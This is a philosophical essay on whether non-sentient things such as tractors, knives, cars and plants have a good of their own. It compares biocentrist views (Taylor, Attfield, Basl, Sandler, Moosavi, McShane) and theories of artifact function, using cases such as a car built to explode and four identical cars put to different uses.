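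The first and last correspond to Feinberg's two senses of "need", and Richard Roe's dirty car illustrates the second. On a working farm the tractor needs the same oil change on all three readings, so it is easy to slide from one to another, as Watson's advice shows. He complains that a machine "suffers" from being inanimate, because owners who give some attention to even their least profitable animal will hand a tractor over to someone who knows and cares nothing about it. He ends by urging owners to treat their machinery as they would their animals, but the reasons he gives are abnormal wear, heavy bills for replacements and a rapid fall in the machine's value. He promises that owners who take his advice will be well repaid, but never suggests that the tractor will be.

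To distinguish the readings, suppose that a farmer buys a new tractor, leaves the old one in a barn and forgets about it, so that nobody wants the old one to run.

The tractor still needs oil to work, because its engine would seize without it, whatever anybody wants. It is equally true that the engine must lose its oil in order to seize, but we do not say that the tractor needs to lose its oil. We speak of what it needs to run because running is part of what tractors are for. Moosavi holds that a machine with no connection to human ends would have capacities but no function, so nothing it failed to do would count as a failure. The tractor in the barn has such a connection because people built it to pull ploughs, and it can plausibly keep that function after its last user has lost interest. Someone who checks the dipstick can therefore still say truly that it needs oil, although this would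 give nobody a reason to fetch any.

If "The tractor needs oil" reports the owner's interest, a change of circumstances can make it false. The farmer's indifference is not enough, because he might get a better price for a tractor in running order, and then oil is in his interest even if he never thinks about it. But if nobody would gain anything from the tractor running, there is no interest left to report, and yet the person with the dipstick still seems to be saying something true. So the sentence cannot always be about the owner, as the case of the owner who wanted his engine to seize for the insurance money already suggested.

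If oil matters to a tractor's welfare, it should still matter when the tractor is left forgotten in a barn, just as a forgotten dog can still be well or badly off. "The tractor needs oil" does still sound right in the barn, but it would sound right simply because the tractor still needs oil in order to work. The fact that no one else cares about the need any more doesn't show that it belongs to the tractor. To support the welfare reading, one would have to point to something about the forgotten tractor that this condition for working leaves out.

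A dog needs water for its kidneys to work, just as a tractor needs oil for its engine to work, but the dog also feels thirsty. The tractor's engine will seize without oil, but there seems to be no further fact about the tractor comparable to the dog's thirst. Basl could reply that the seized engine is itself the loss, since it frustrates the tractor's end. That reply restates the view that frustrating a thing's end harms it, and the case of the barn gives no independent support for that view.

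Suppose a thistle is growing by the barn door. Nobody wants it there, it needs water to live, and as far as we know it does not feel thirst. Feinberg would treat it the same way as the tractor. Anyone who thinks the thistle loses something in a drought must point to a further fact about it that is not a feeling, and Attfield would point to its health. Setting aside what people want doesn't settle whether he is right, but it does show that a biocentrist needs more than the observation that plants have needs when nobody is looking after them, because the same is true of the tractor.

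### Good for the knife, or good for its functioning

Moosavi treats "good for" the way Feinberg treats "needs". She takes handwashing to benefit the knife's functioning, not the knife itself. Handwashing keeps the edge fine enough for thin slices and lets the curved blade go on rocking across the chopping board.

Paraphrases of this kind are easy to make. We can truly say that water is good for a dog's functioning, but this leaves out the dog's thirst. So being able to talk about the knife's functioning instead of the knife does not show that we lose nothing by doing so.

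The paraphrase would be inadequate if something could be good or bad for the knife in a way that neither its functioning nor people's interests accounted for. There are cases like this among animals. Breeders have produced chickens that gain weight so quickly that some of them can barely walk. A rich diet may help such a bird function as a source of meat while making its life worse. "Bad for the bird" can't then mean "bad for its functioning", which the diet improves, or "bad for the farmer", who benefits.

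A similar case is hard to construct for a knife. Grinding the blade every week keeps it sharp but wears it away. This harms the knife only by threatening its ability to cut in ten years' time, which is also part of its functioning. A medieval knife in a museum is more difficult for Moosavi. Damp air is bad for it, although nobody will ever cut anything with it again and the curator may not care whether it could. "Bad for its functioning" is the wrong paraphrase here, unless we say that the knife's function is now to be an exhibit. Still, the curator and the visitors want the knife intact, and their interest explains why we call the damp bad. A case that refuted the paraphrase would have to exclude them too. Suppose that damp spoils the pattern on a blade that everyone has forgotten, without making it any less sharp. Moosavi would be wrong if the *knife* were worse off for that, but it seems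 that only the pattern has changed.

Failing to find a case where what is good for a knife differs from what is good for its functioning does not prove Moosavi right. Basl thinks a knife's ends fix its interests, so if he is right, we should expect no such case. He can agree that whatever is good for the knife is also good for its functioning, and add that the knife benefits. Moosavi herself cannot treat the lack of a case as decisive, because she thinks the function argument, properly understood, does give interests to oaks, and an oak has no thirst to set it apart from a knife. She treats them differently because a knife's functions serve its users, while at least some of an oak's functions serve the oak.

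## Whether a car's purpose is its own, as a tree's is

If you tread on a seedling, you may crush the vascular system that carries its water, minerals and sugars, and the plant will die. If a rock tears open a car's sump, the lubrication system loses its oil, the engine overheats and the car stops. McShane uses these two systems to explain a problem that biocentrists have faced since the 1980s. Both systems are organised towards an end, and the damage defeats that end. But the early biocentrists wanted to say that crushing the vascular system harms the plant, while tearing open the sump does not harm the car, although it may well harm the driver.

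They meant to argue that we should take plants' interests into account, so they first had to show that plants have interests. They wanted to exclude cars because they expected critics to reject any theory that gave cars interests. According to Moosavi, Dussault has named this objection "reductio ad artificium".

The problem of scope arises from how biocentrists explained the harm to the plant, which began with a comparison between plants and rocks. Breaking a rock in half changes its structure as much as treading on a seedling changes the seedling's, but the rock is no worse off, because it was not doing anything that the break could interrupt. The seedling was keeping itself alive, and its vessels were helping. Biocentrists concluded that a thing can be harmed if it is organised towards ends. This distinguishes a plant from a rock, but it does not exclude the car, whose pump circulates oil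 so that the engine can keep turning the wheels.

A biocentrist who holds that a plant has a good of its own and a car does not therefore needs a further difference between them. Basl calls the belief in such a difference "a central dogma of environmental ethics" in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* (2012).

### Purposes on loan

One proposal is that a car's purposes belong to people. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made a case for this in *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He distinguishes what is useful, because it helps to achieve some end, from what is beneficial, because it promotes the good of some being. Both are claims about causes and effects, but calling something beneficial also claims that the effect contributes to some being's good.

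Von Wright finds it natural enough to say that lubrication is beneficial for a car, and lubrication does keep a car in good order. But a car is in good order when it is fit to serve human purposes. One can therefore argue that lubrication serves the good of the owner or user, if anyone's, and not the good of the car itself.

Von Wright adds that a being has a good only if it makes literal sense to say that it is well or ill, that it thrives, or that it is happy or miserable. A driver whose car keeps needing overhauls may say that the car doesn't like the local roads, but this is a metaphor. Von Wright thinks such words apply literally only to things that have a life, which include plants but not cars.

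This draws the line where biocentrists want it, but von Wright says little about why having a life should matter. Later in the chapter he explains that what makes a human organ bad is the pain it causes and the wants it frustrates, or would frustrate in a normal person. A seedling with crushed vessels has no pain and no frustrated wants. If his explanation covered every kind of organ, the seedling would be no worse off than the car. If it covers only organs like ours, he still has to explain what is bad about the seedling's condition.

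Paul Taylor gave the proposal its best-known form in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He accepts that a machine can have goals, but calls them "derivative" and those of a living thing "original". To explain why a car has an oil pump, we have to mention engineers who wanted the engine to last because drivers wanted to get somewhere. We can explain why a wild plant has roots without mentioning what anybody wanted.

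Attfield points out that purposes cannot all come from somewhere else. If we explain the purposes of machines by those of conscious beings, some conscious beings must not be machines. This is a good reason to think that conscious beings have original purposes, but it does not show that an oak has any. The oak could lack borrowed purposes because it has no purposes at all.

### Capacities and origins

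Attfield does not try to show that oaks have purposes. He was replying to the philosopher Frederik Kaufman, who argued in 1994 that if trees have interests, so do machines. Kaufman regards talk of purposes as a convenient way to describe both trees and machines, and one we could replace with an account of how they work. He thinks we give up such talk more readily for machines because their builders usually understand the mechanism.

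Attfield replies that this misdescribes machines. Someone who knows exactly how a lawnmower works can still say that it is for cutting grass, because its designers gave it that purpose. He takes having ends of one's own to mean having conscious purposes, and would rather not say that plants have ends at all. He therefore does not need the function argument. In his view, a living thing flourishes when it develops most of the inherited capacities characteristic of its kind, and anything that can flourish in this way can be benefited or harmed. A crushed vascular system harms the seedling because it prevents the seedling from maturing.

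A car has capacities too, and Attfield admits that since it can be damaged, it seems to have a good of some sort. But he observes that we speak of *damaging* and *repairing* machines, and of *injuring* and *healing* living things. He thinks we use different words for machines because their good depends entirely on human purposes. He gives the same answer to anyone who calls a well-kept engine healthy.

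The evidence from vocabulary is weak, because we use some of the same words for living things and machines. Doctors speak of nerve damage, and surgeons repair heart valves. Von Wright thought it natural to say that a violent shock does *harm* to a watch. Without this evidence, Attfield's argument that a car's good is not its own rests on the claim that this good depends on our purposes, which is close to what Taylor had said.

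Attfield's case for the plant is more distinctive, although the word "inherited" is misleading. Kaufman had asked about an organism that arose by spontaneous generation, with no ancestors. Attfield agrees that if it were exactly like an evolved organism in structure and behaviour, it would be indefensible to deny it interests. By "inherited capacities" he means only that the organism has received a certain nature, whether from ancestors or not. On his view, it has interests because this nature includes capacities for growth, self-maintenance and reproduction.

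This does separate the seedling from an ordinary car. A critic can still ask why exercising these capacities should benefit the seedling, when carrying passengers does not benefit the car. Attfield says that a living thing's good derives from its own nature alone. That may be true, but the critic is asking him to explain why it is.

Gary Varner takes almost the opposite view in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998). He argues that whether a thing has interests depends on how its functions originated. Plants have vessels that carry water because, over many generations, plants with such vessels left more offspring, whereas cars have oil pumps because engineers fitted them. If only natural selection can produce the kind of function that gives a thing interests, damage to the vessels harms the plant, but damage to the pump does not harm the car. Varner's criterion also has the advantage that biologists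 can investigate whether something meets it without appealing to purposes in nature.

Moosavi objects that he does not explain why the difference in origin matters to whether a thing has a good. McShane suggests that it may have seemed to matter because an engineer's intentions are distinct from the welfare of the engineer's product. But natural selection is also distinct from the welfare of what it produces. Some plants left more offspring than others, and nothing in that process aimed at the welfare of any of them. So if the history of a car's parts does not show what is good for the car, the history of a plant's parts may not show what is good for the plant either.

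### Two meanings of "derived"

John Basl and Ronald Sandler question what Taylor means by "derivative." According to Moosavi, they consider two meanings: a thing's ends might be derivative because the thing exists only to serve someone else's purposes, or because we cannot adequately explain its ends without mentioning someone else's intentions. Basl and Sandler argue that neither fact prevents the ends from being the thing's own.

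The first meaning can be tested on sheep. Farmers breed them for wool and meat, and many would not exist if nobody had a use for them. Yet breaking a sheep's legs is bad for the sheep, whether or not anyone minds. So a thing can be made for the use of others and still have a good of its own.

The problem with the second meaning is that some of our own ends are derived. Parents influence what their children come to care about, and a full explanation of why a woman wants to be a musician may have to mention what her parents intended. But she is still the one who wants it and who will be disappointed if she fails. Basl and Sandler conclude that Taylor has confused where an end came from with whose end it is.

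A sentientist might object that sheep and musicians can feel, so we can't infer anything from these examples about things that cannot. But crops are also bred for our use, and a biocentrist will not want to say that a drought harms wild grasses but not a field of wheat. Wheat is a fair example against Taylor, who already accepts that plants have a good. It would not persuade a sentientist, but Basl and Sandler are not trying to persuade one here.

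Neither the wheat nor the sheep is a counterexample to Varner. Breeders have changed the sheep's fleece, but its legs evolved long before anyone kept sheep, so Varner can say that natural selection gave the legs their function. To test his view, we need an organism that people have designed from scratch. McShane imagines such a plant, identical to an evolved one in structure and behaviour. If you trod on both plants and destroyed their vascular systems, Varner would have to say that you had harmed only the evolved one. It is hard to believe that we would need to know a dying plant's history to tell whether dying was bad for it. The synthetic plant is imaginary, but it still tests whether his criterion gives the right result.

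These cases show that a derived end can be a thing's own, but not that a derived end is enough to give a thing a good. The sheep might have a good because it can feel, and the synthetic plant because it is alive, even though people made them. A car might have no such basis for a good. If so, Taylor gave a poor explanation of why a car has no good of its own, but he could still be right that it has none.

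Basl and Sandler therefore also need an argument that ends are sufficient. It begins with the selection of parts:

1. Designers choose a car's parts because of what the parts do.
2. A thing whose parts exist because of such a selection process is organised towards ends.
3. Whatever is organised towards ends has a good of its own.
4. So a car has a good of its own.

The corresponding argument for plants replaces the designers with natural selection. Someone who accepts that argument but rejects this one must explain why the kind of selection matters, and Basl and Sandler think that nobody has done so. In *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013), they describe the result for ordinary artifacts as a drawback of their view, which they accept as the best solution to the puzzle about synthetic organisms.

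### Basl's definitions

Basl develops the account in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019). Moosavi quotes his definitions for organisms that cannot feel, which amount to this:

- An organism O has an end E just in case O's ancestors underwent selection for E, where the selection operated on individual organisms.
- X is good for O if and only if X promotes one of O's ends, and bad for O if and only if X frustrates one of them.

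"Selection for E" means that organisms did better *because* they achieved E, not merely that E accompanied something else that helped them. Plants whose vessels carried water grew and reproduced better than plants whose vessels did not. Carrying water is therefore one of the seedling's ends, and crushing its vessels is bad for it.

Basl claims three advantages for the account. It gives us a way to find out what is good for an organism without guessing or treating the organism as if it were a person. It does not reduce the organism's good to anyone else's. And it explains why the good is good *for the organism*, since the ends are the organism's own.

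The definitions mention ancestors, which a car does not have. But as McShane explains, Basl thinks that selection by designers can give a thing interests just as natural selection can. Engineers chose the lubrication system because it keeps the engine from overheating. A torn sump defeats that purpose, so it is bad for the car. Basl makes this easier to accept by denying that such interests matter morally.

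His account also implies that a plant that came together by pure chance would have no ends, because it would have no selection history, and so nothing could be good or bad for it. If such a plant were wilting beside a factory-made car with a torn sump, Basl would have to say that the car was badly off and the plant was not. Basl and Sandler accept that a chance-made organism would lack a good, because they know of no better account of what gives ordinary plants one. Attfield, by contrast, grants interests to the chance-made plant and denies them to the car.

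Whether one accepts this consequence probably depends on how one thinks of ends. If an end is something a thing is *supposed* to achieve, it makes sense that a plant with no history has none, because nothing could have set the standard. But if harm depends on what happens to a thing from now on, it is strange that wilting should be bad for one plant and not for another with exactly the same prospects.

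### From a history to a benefit

Moosavi divides Basl's reasoning into two steps. Basl first infers an end from the selection of a part, then infers an interest from that end. Moosavi finds both inferences plausible for organisms, but she does not think Basl has explained why they work.

Her objection to the first step draws on Bedau's examples of things that persist because of what they do, but not for any purpose. One is the stick pinned by its own backwash. Basl could reply that the stick does not reproduce, so it has no selection history of the right kind. That reply is harder to make about Bedau's other example, the simple replicating crystals that make up some clays. Bedau argues that populations of these crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection. Certain crystals become common because their effects help them make more crystals like themselves, yet nobody concludes that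 producing those effects is a crystal's purpose.

Basl's definition applies only to organisms, so it does not give ends to the crystals. But he cannot rely on that restriction, since he has already extended his account to cars, which are not organisms either. He could instead accept that the crystals have interests too, and add that these also have no moral importance. That would be consistent, but it would leave his notion of an interest with very little content, because saying that a crystal has an interest in something would tell us little beyond the crystal's history.

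The problem with the second step is that a thing may have an end without benefiting from it, as in Moosavi's example of eyes. Similarly, a car's oil filter is for catching grit, but we would not ordinarily say that the filter is better off as it fills up.

One might answer that some parts do get something back. A heart receives some of the oxygenated blood it pumps, so its pumping helps to keep it alive. Moosavi replies that whether staying alive benefits the *heart* is a further question. The same question applies to the oil pump. The oil it circulates also lubricates the pump and makes it last longer, but that does not show that the pump has anything to gain from lasting.

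Basl includes the requirement about individual organisms partly to avoid questions about whether a whole organism has the ends of its parts. In effect, the requirement makes the seedling the beneficiary rather than its vessels. This seems right, but Moosavi thinks that selection history cannot explain it, because the vessels are as much a product of natural selection as the plant is. To decide which of them benefits, we need some other idea of what has something at stake.

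She traces both problems to Basl's attempt to infer what is good for something from facts about the past. An activity is not good for a thing just because it led to the thing's existence, unless we already assume that its existence or survival is good. McShane makes a related point with a car designed to explode.

### Who gains when the oil circulates

Moosavi thinks the function argument can succeed if it starts from a different view of functions. She favours the view that we cannot call something a function unless we already take its performance to be good for someone. Bedau and the philosopher Peter McLaughlin have defended this value-based view, and Larry Wright, whose definition began the modern debate, had come to accept it by 2013. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but we say it is for pumping because the animal needs its blood to circulate and gains nothing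 from the noise.

If this is right, functions do not produce interests. They are evidence of them, because wherever there is a function there must already be somebody who benefits. Moosavi's version of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Living organisms are functionally organised.
2. If something has a function, some being with a good of its own benefits when the function is performed well.
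3. At least some of the functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the interests of anyone outside the organism.
4. The beneficiary of those functions must therefore be the organism itself.
5. So every living organism has a good of its own.

The second premise does not identify the beneficiary. We can look for one by asking what each function is for. The oil pump circulates oil to protect the engine, the engine turns the wheels, and the wheels move the car so that it can carry people. Here we have to look outside the car, because carrying people counts as its function only in relation to what people want.

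The seedling's vessels carry water to its leaves, which use it to make the sugar the plant needs to grow. The vessels have this function whether or not anyone outside the plant wants it to grow. The vessels of a dandelion in a lawn have the same function as those of a prize marrow, although the gardener would be glad to see the dandelion die.

This gives "derived" a third meaning, which Moosavi thinks Basl and Sandler missed. They asked whether people *caused* a thing to exist with its ends, whereas she asks whether those ends would count as ends at all if they had no connection with anyone else's. A car's would not, since a machine with no connection to human ends has nothing it is supposed to do. The car's function depends on human purposes generally, such as those of its makers or of the people who ordinarily use cars, so one driver who uses a car to intimidate cyclists does not make that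 its function.

Moosavi can also explain the case of the Merino sheep. People bred it to have wool suited to making cloth, and producing wool is one of its ends only because we want the wool. But the sheep also has ends that do not depend on us, such as growing and staying alive, and its legs and heart serve those. Basl and Sandler are therefore right that something made for our use can have a good of its own. On Moosavi's view, they are wrong to extend this conclusion to the car, because all of a car's ends depend on us.

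Moosavi draws further support from the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, who observes that we ascribe functions both to a car and to its parts, but normally only to the parts of an organism. It makes sense to ask what an oak's roots are for, but odd to ask what the oak is for, unless somebody planted it as a windbreak. Nicholson explains that ascribing a function to a thing implies that something else benefits from its operation. The roots benefit the oak and the car benefits its users, but the oak does not have to benefit anything else.

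This does not prove that a car has no interests. The driver benefits from the lubrication system, but the car might benefit too, just as a sheepdog, and not only the farmer, may benefit from herding. Moosavi concludes only that a car's *functions* give us no reason to think it has interests, because we can explain them without supposing that the car benefits.

### A good that depends on others

McShane challenges the attempt to find a good that is a thing's *own* by asking what "own" means. It cannot mean that nobody else shares the good, because people can have interests in common. Nor can it mean that others had no part in causing it, because no organism creates itself. The remaining possibility seems to be a kind of isolation test, in which we ignore everyone else's interests and preferences and ask whether anything is still good for the thing. A car appears to fail this test, because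 without people and their preferences there would be no grounds for saying that a working oil pump was good for it.

But some plants also appear to fail the test. Certain trees depend on rhizobia, bacteria that live among their roots and fix nitrogen in the soil. Some soil conditions are bad for these trees only because they are bad for the bacteria, so we can't explain why the soil is bad for the tree without considering what is good for the bacteria. McShane worries that the test treats organisms that depend heavily on one another as if they were cars. She wonders whether the demand for a good of one's own reflects a Western preference for self-sufficiency, but she also notes that it helps explain why an individual's interests should not disappear into those of a group.

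Moosavi's third meaning of "derived" suggests an answer. The bacteria supply nitrogen that the tree uses to grow, and they help determine what it needs, but the tree's growth is not an end merely because it serves them. A tree can therefore depend on others for everything it needs and still have a good of its own. A driver, however, does not supply something that the car uses for an end of its own, because on Moosavi's account the car would have no ends without people like the driver.

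### What the value-based view takes for granted

Moosavi's argument depends on the second premise, that every function has a beneficiary. She acknowledges that many philosophers of biology reject it because they do not think a scientific account of nature should refer to value. She does not try to settle that dispute. She claims that the function argument fails without the value-based view, and so does her explanation of why cars are different.

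One might object that the argument is circular because it builds value into the idea of a function and then draws a conclusion about what is good for plants. Moosavi reasonably replies that philosophers have argued for the value-based view to make sense of biology, not to defend plants. The view also does not itself say that organisms are the beneficiaries, so one could accept the second premise and still ask who benefits when a seedling's vessels carry water.

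The first premise faces a more serious difficulty. Moosavi notes that many philosophers of biology now believe that "function" has several meanings, which suit different kinds of explanation. When a botanist says that the function of certain vessels is to carry water, she may mean only that plants have such vessels today because they carried water in the past, without supposing that anything benefits. The argument requires the vessels to have a function in the value-based sense, and a sentientist can deny that they do while accepting everything botanists have discovered about them.

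Synthetic organisms create a problem for the third premise. Suppose engineers design a bacterium from scratch to produce a drug. They include a molecular pump in its membrane because the bacterium would die without one, and they want it alive only so that it can make the drug. We can then explain what the pump is for in the same way as we did for the oil pump. It keeps the bacterium alive, the bacterium makes the drug, and the drug helps patients. The explanation ends with a beneficiary outside the bacterium, as it did outside the car.

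Moosavi would say that the bacterium also has ends that do not depend on us, such as maintaining itself, and that the membrane pump serves those too. Most biocentrists would expect this. But Basl can ask why keeping the bacterium going is the bacterium's own end if keeping the engine going is not the car's. Moosavi cannot simply answer that the pump helps the bacterium maintain itself, because she denies that contributing to a system's persistence is enough to show that anything benefits.

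She would have to answer that we already think of the bacterium as having something to lose. She admits that the function argument cannot establish independently which things have interests, and offers it to clarify what we are committed to when we describe things as functionally organised. For someone who already thinks that a dying bacterium is failing by a standard of its own, the argument explains why the same need not be true of a car. But someone who sees the bacterium as a very small drug factory will say that its pumps, like the car's, work for the people who built it.

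## Whether a car built to explode benefits from exploding

Designers can give a part the purpose of destroying the thing it belongs to. McShane imagines designing a car with a button that blows it up, after a delay that gives her time to escape. The button's purpose is to cause the explosion, since she put it there for that. On Basl's account of interests, the ends that designers select for determine what is good for the thing they design, so exploding should be good for the car. McShane objects that being blown up is bad for a car, if anything is.

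Her argument does not require cars to have a welfare, since someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad for a car can still agree that fitting the button does not make the explosion a benefit. A designer might even set out to harm what she makes. Basl's account seems to rule this out, because once the designer gives a part a destructive purpose, fulfilling that purpose becomes good for the car. Appealing to why a design spreads, instead of what designers intend, would not help Basl. If exploding cars sold well and other manufacturers copied the button, the explosions would explain why the button spread, but the cars would be no better off for exploding.

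The example also casts doubt on step 3 of the argument on the car's behalf, that what stops a thing from fulfilling its purpose is bad for it. Suppose that a film crew builds the car to explode on camera, but a wire corrodes and the button does nothing. Because the car's purpose is to explode, step 3 implies that the corrosion is bad for it, even though the corrosion is all that keeps the car in one piece.

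On Korsgaard's definition of functional good, the corrosion is still bad for the car, because sound wiring is one of the properties that let the car do its work. But the explosion is not good for the car, because it preserves none of those properties. Similarly, keeping a match dry is good for it in this sense, but striking it is not, because that uses it up. So even in the functional sense of "good for", a thing need not benefit from performing its function.

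Comparing the car to a firework makes the intuition about the car less secure. Nobody thinks that exploding is bad for a firework, although it leaves the firework in no better state than the car. Perhaps we think exploding is bad for a car only because we know that cars are usually for driving. If so, the intuition depends on function. Basl could then say that exploding is good for a car that exists only to explode, and that this sounds odd because such cars are rare. But we do not normally think that exploding is good for a firework either. A firework that fizzles out disappoints the people watching it. That is enough for McShane, who only needs to show that serving a designer's purpose is not always good for the thing designed.

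### Leaf pores in a dry climate

McShane's parallel example is a plant, which should trouble biocentrists more because they already agree that plants can be harmed. The plant's ancestors evolved in a warm, moist climate. Pores in their leaves kept them cool by releasing water vapour quickly, and they were in little danger of drying out. The climate then became cool and dry. On the selection-history account, the pores' function is still to release water quickly, because natural selection favoured them for doing so. But the plant now needs little cooling, and losing water may kill it. Even having the ability to lose water quickly probably puts it at a disadvantage. McShane assumes that death is bad for living things if anything is, and few biocentrists would disagree.

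Function and survival can conflict even when the climate stays the same. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that in certain species of salmon, the individual dies because its sex organs perform their function. A biocentrist could answer that breeding is good for a salmon even when it is fatal. But McShane argues that a plant seems to sacrifice its own good for its offspring when it responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds, and that it could not do so if its good consisted in reproducing.

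### The reply from nested ends

Basl replies that such examples describe the function of a part too narrowly. He follows a 1995 article by Goode and Griffiths in holding that a part can have several nested ends. The pores are for releasing water quickly, for releasing it at a rate that suits the surroundings, and for helping the plant survive and reproduce. All these descriptions are true, since natural selection would not have favoured the pores if rapid water loss had not suited the climate. Basl leaves open how to rank the ends. If the widest one takes priority, losing water quickly in a dry climate is not good for the plant, because it no longer helps the plant survive or reproduce.

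Whether this reply helps with the car depends on why the car has the button. A spy's car might carry its owner for years and have the button only as a last resort. Exploding would end its use as transport, so if transport is its widest end, Basl can call the explosion bad for it. The film crew's car has no such wider end. Its button serves the explosion and the explosion serves the film, so all of its nested ends require its destruction. A plant's widest ends include its own survival, but a car's might not, because its makers may not want it to survive.

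McShane answers that Basl's nested ends must all come from a history of selection, however many there are. A random mutation might make one plant's pores close in dry air and so save its life. Selection has never favoured pores for doing this, so she concludes that, on this account, closing them cannot be among the plant's interests. Similarly, a designed thing might benefit from an effect that no designer foresaw and that none of its parts is there to produce.

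Basl can avoid part of this problem because his definition counts whatever promotes an organism's ends as good for it. Survival is one of the plant's ends and the mutation promotes it, so the mutation is good for the plant despite having no history. By the same reasoning, a paint that designers chose for its colour is good for the car if it also prevents rust, because it helps the car keep carrying people.

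The answer is more convincing when the unforeseen effect serves nothing the designers wanted. Suppose the film crew chooses heavy steel panels because they will look impressive flying through the air, but the panels hold the car together when the charge goes off. Basl must say this is bad for the car. Calling it a benefit would require assuming that survival is good for a car, and the crew's intentions do not settle whether it is.

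### Three views of what a car is for

The spy's car and the film crew's car might be physically identical, so something besides their construction must make their purposes different. Philosophers who study artifacts disagree about what that is.

One answer is that a car is for whatever its designers intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Karen Neander held in 1991 that an artifact has a function once a designer selects it for an effect she believes or hopes it will have, so even a prototype that never works has a function. On the Encyclopedia's account, the idea also covers users, such as a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe. That makes it hard to explain why shoes are not for hammering. Lynne Rudder Baker avoids this problem by counting only the intentions of designers and makers. Juvshik notes in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*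 that a car can juice oranges by driving over them, but nobody makes cars for that.

Cummins mostly sets designers' intentions aside, because scientists also analyse the functions of hearts and brains, which nobody designed. On his causal-role view, a part's function is its contribution to something that a larger system can do. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker or machine on it can perform a certain task. When we explain how the line does this, we cite those tasks, and each is the function of the worker or machine that performs it. More exactly, the function of x in a system S is to do F, relative to an analysis of S's capacity to do G, when:

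- x is able to do F in S, and
- the analysis adequately explains S's capacity to do G partly by citing x's ability to do F.

An oil pump (x) in a car (S) has the function of circulating oil (F), relative to an explanation of how the car carries people (G). To explain how the film crew's car explodes, we cite the button and the charge, and the oil pump has no function relative to that explanation.

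A function in this sense need not benefit anything. Cummins says that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling flight even if flying had begun to undermine the species' survival. Things can also acquire functions of this kind very easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a piece of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt seems to have a function relative to the pipe's capacity to control the flow. Cummins can reply that such an analysis is worthwhile only when the parts' abilities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind from it, which is not true of the dirt.

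This flexibility makes the view unsuitable as an account of interests, which Cummins did not design it to be. McShane observes that the tissue that carries water up a tree also has the function of making woodworkers rich, relative to an economy's capacity to generate profits. If a tree's welfare consisted in its parts performing all their functions, making woodworkers rich would be part of its welfare.

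Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from what people do with artifacts. A use plan is a series of actions, including handling objects, that someone takes in order to reach a goal. For example, a plan for making coffee includes pouring water into the pot and filling the filter with ground coffee. A thing's function is a capacity that helps such a plan to succeed. For a driver to be justified in saying that her car's function is to carry people, she must meet several conditions:

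- She believes that the car can carry people.
- She believes that driving it will get her where she is going, partly because it can carry people.
- She can justify these beliefs.
- She has passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

A car's noise and pollution are not among its functions, because the plan for driving it does not rely on them. Houkes and Vermaas also distinguish the proper use of an artifact, which follows a plan that a society has established, from occasional uses, such as opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver. Established plans can change while the object stays the same. Aspirin was originally a painkiller, but people now also take it to prevent blood clots, so the same tablet can have a different function in each plan.

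### Four cars from the same factory

Suppose four cars of the same model leave the factory on the same day. One owner drives hers to work. Another enters his in a demolition derby, where drivers ram each other until only one car can still move. A farmer turns the third car into a hen house, and a museum displays the fourth without driving it.

The table gives examples of what counts as damage to each car on each view. On the causal-role view, this depends on which capacity we choose to explain. For the table, we chose each car's capacity to serve its present use.

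| Car | Designer's intention | Causal role | Use plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In daily use | Failed brakes or a seized engine | Failed brakes or a seized engine | Failed brakes or a seized engine |
| In a demolition derby | Anything that makes it unfit for the road, such as a smashed headlamp | Loss of the ability to move or to ram other cars | A broken axle during the contest, but not after it |
| Used as a hen house | A seized engine or a missing wheel | A hole that lets in rain or foxes | A hole that lets in foxes, or a hatch that the farmer cannot open |
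| In a museum | A seized engine or perished brake hoses | Rust that hides what the car looked like | Rust, or new paint that misleads visitors |

The views agree about the car in daily use because its owner uses it as its designers intended. The designer's-intention view gives the strangest results for the other cars. It implies that the hen house is badly damaged, although it keeps the hens dry and the farmer has no complaints. It also implies that a conservator makes the museum car worse when she drains its oil to keep it from leaking onto the floor. A defender can say that these are facts about how the cars perform *as cars*, although they matter only to someone who wants to drive one.

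The causal-role view and the use-plan view differ when nobody has a plan for using the object. Suppose stray hens start roosting in an abandoned car. On Cummins's view, the roof has the function of keeping them dry if we are explaining how the car shelters them. On Houkes and Vermaas's view, the car is not a hen house, because nobody has devised a plan for keeping hens in it, and the hens cannot pass one on. If a branch falls through the roof, the hens get wet on either view, but a hen house has been damaged only if we count the car as one. It would be strange if the car's own welfare depended on that too.

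The derby car comes closest to the exploding one. Its driver expects it to end up as scrap, and his plan may succeed even if the winning blow also breaks the car's axle. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that a car wrecked beyond repair is no longer a car, only a twisted mass of steel and plastic. If so, neither the derby nor the explosion leaves behind a car that could be worse off. That doesn't prove the destruction was harmless, because many people think death is bad for an animal even though it leaves no animal behind. But they think the animal loses something by dying, such as the life it would have enjoyed, and it is not clear what the car loses.

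### Whether a car must have a purpose

One might defend the designer's-intention view by claiming that carrying people is what makes something a car. The hen house would then keep that purpose as long as it remained a car. Juvshik rejects the theory behind this defence, which he calls function essentialism. It holds that every artifact has a function, and that each kind of artifact has a function that all its members have and nothing else does.

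Juvshik's examples of artifacts without functions include doodles from a dull meeting, some sandcastles, and artworks that their makers meant to be useless. The philosopher Randall Dipert would reply that an artwork's function is whatever reason the artist had for making it. Juvshik answers by imagining that he has a fight with his boyfriend and builds a chair to calm himself down. That was his reason for building the chair, but the chair is for sitting on. If he were upset again, it would be odd to hand him the chair, because building it is what calmed him.

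Members of a kind need not share a function either. Juvshik uses the psychologist Paul Bloom's example of a boat whose maker never intends it to go in the water. We would still call it a boat if it had the structure and materials of one. The philosopher Simon Evnine thinks that such a boat has the function of carrying people or goods over water because it is a boat, but that its maker's wish to keep it for show suppresses that function. Juvshik denies that it has that function at all. If someone took the boat out on a lake, the maker could fairly protest, "That's not what my boat is for!" He concedes that the protest would have less force if someone else owned the boat by then.

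A manufacturer might likewise build a car purely for a motor show. If Juvshik is right, it would still be a car, but carrying people would not be its purpose. An empty sump would then not count as damage by its designers' standard.

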